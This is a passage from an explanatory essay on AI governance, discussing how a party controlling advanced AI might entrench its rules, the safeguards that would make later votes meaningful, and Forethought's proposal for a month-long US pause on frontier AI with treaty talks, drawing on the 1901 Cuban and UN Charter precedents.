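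A later vote on the controller's rules, even if honestly counted, would mean little if the controller stayed in charge under the same rules after losing. Cuban delegates faced a similar problem in 1901, when voting no would have meant continued military rule. Voters would also need sources of information that the controller's AI did not run, and a way to make the controller comply with the result. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could be stable against everything except a few accepted causes of change, such as democratic voting. AI enforcement could then protect the right to amend the rules instead of the rules themselves.

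All these safeguards are easier to obtain early. Forethought has proposed that the United States pause frontier AI development for a month once AI reaches an agreed threshold, and invite other countries to draft treaties, though it concedes that enforcement might not work. The founding of the United Nations suggests what such talks might achieve. Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter* (2026) concludes that the great powers' veto was probably almost inevitable, but that France might easily not have received one. Intellectuals and civil society groups also played a significant part in the drafting.
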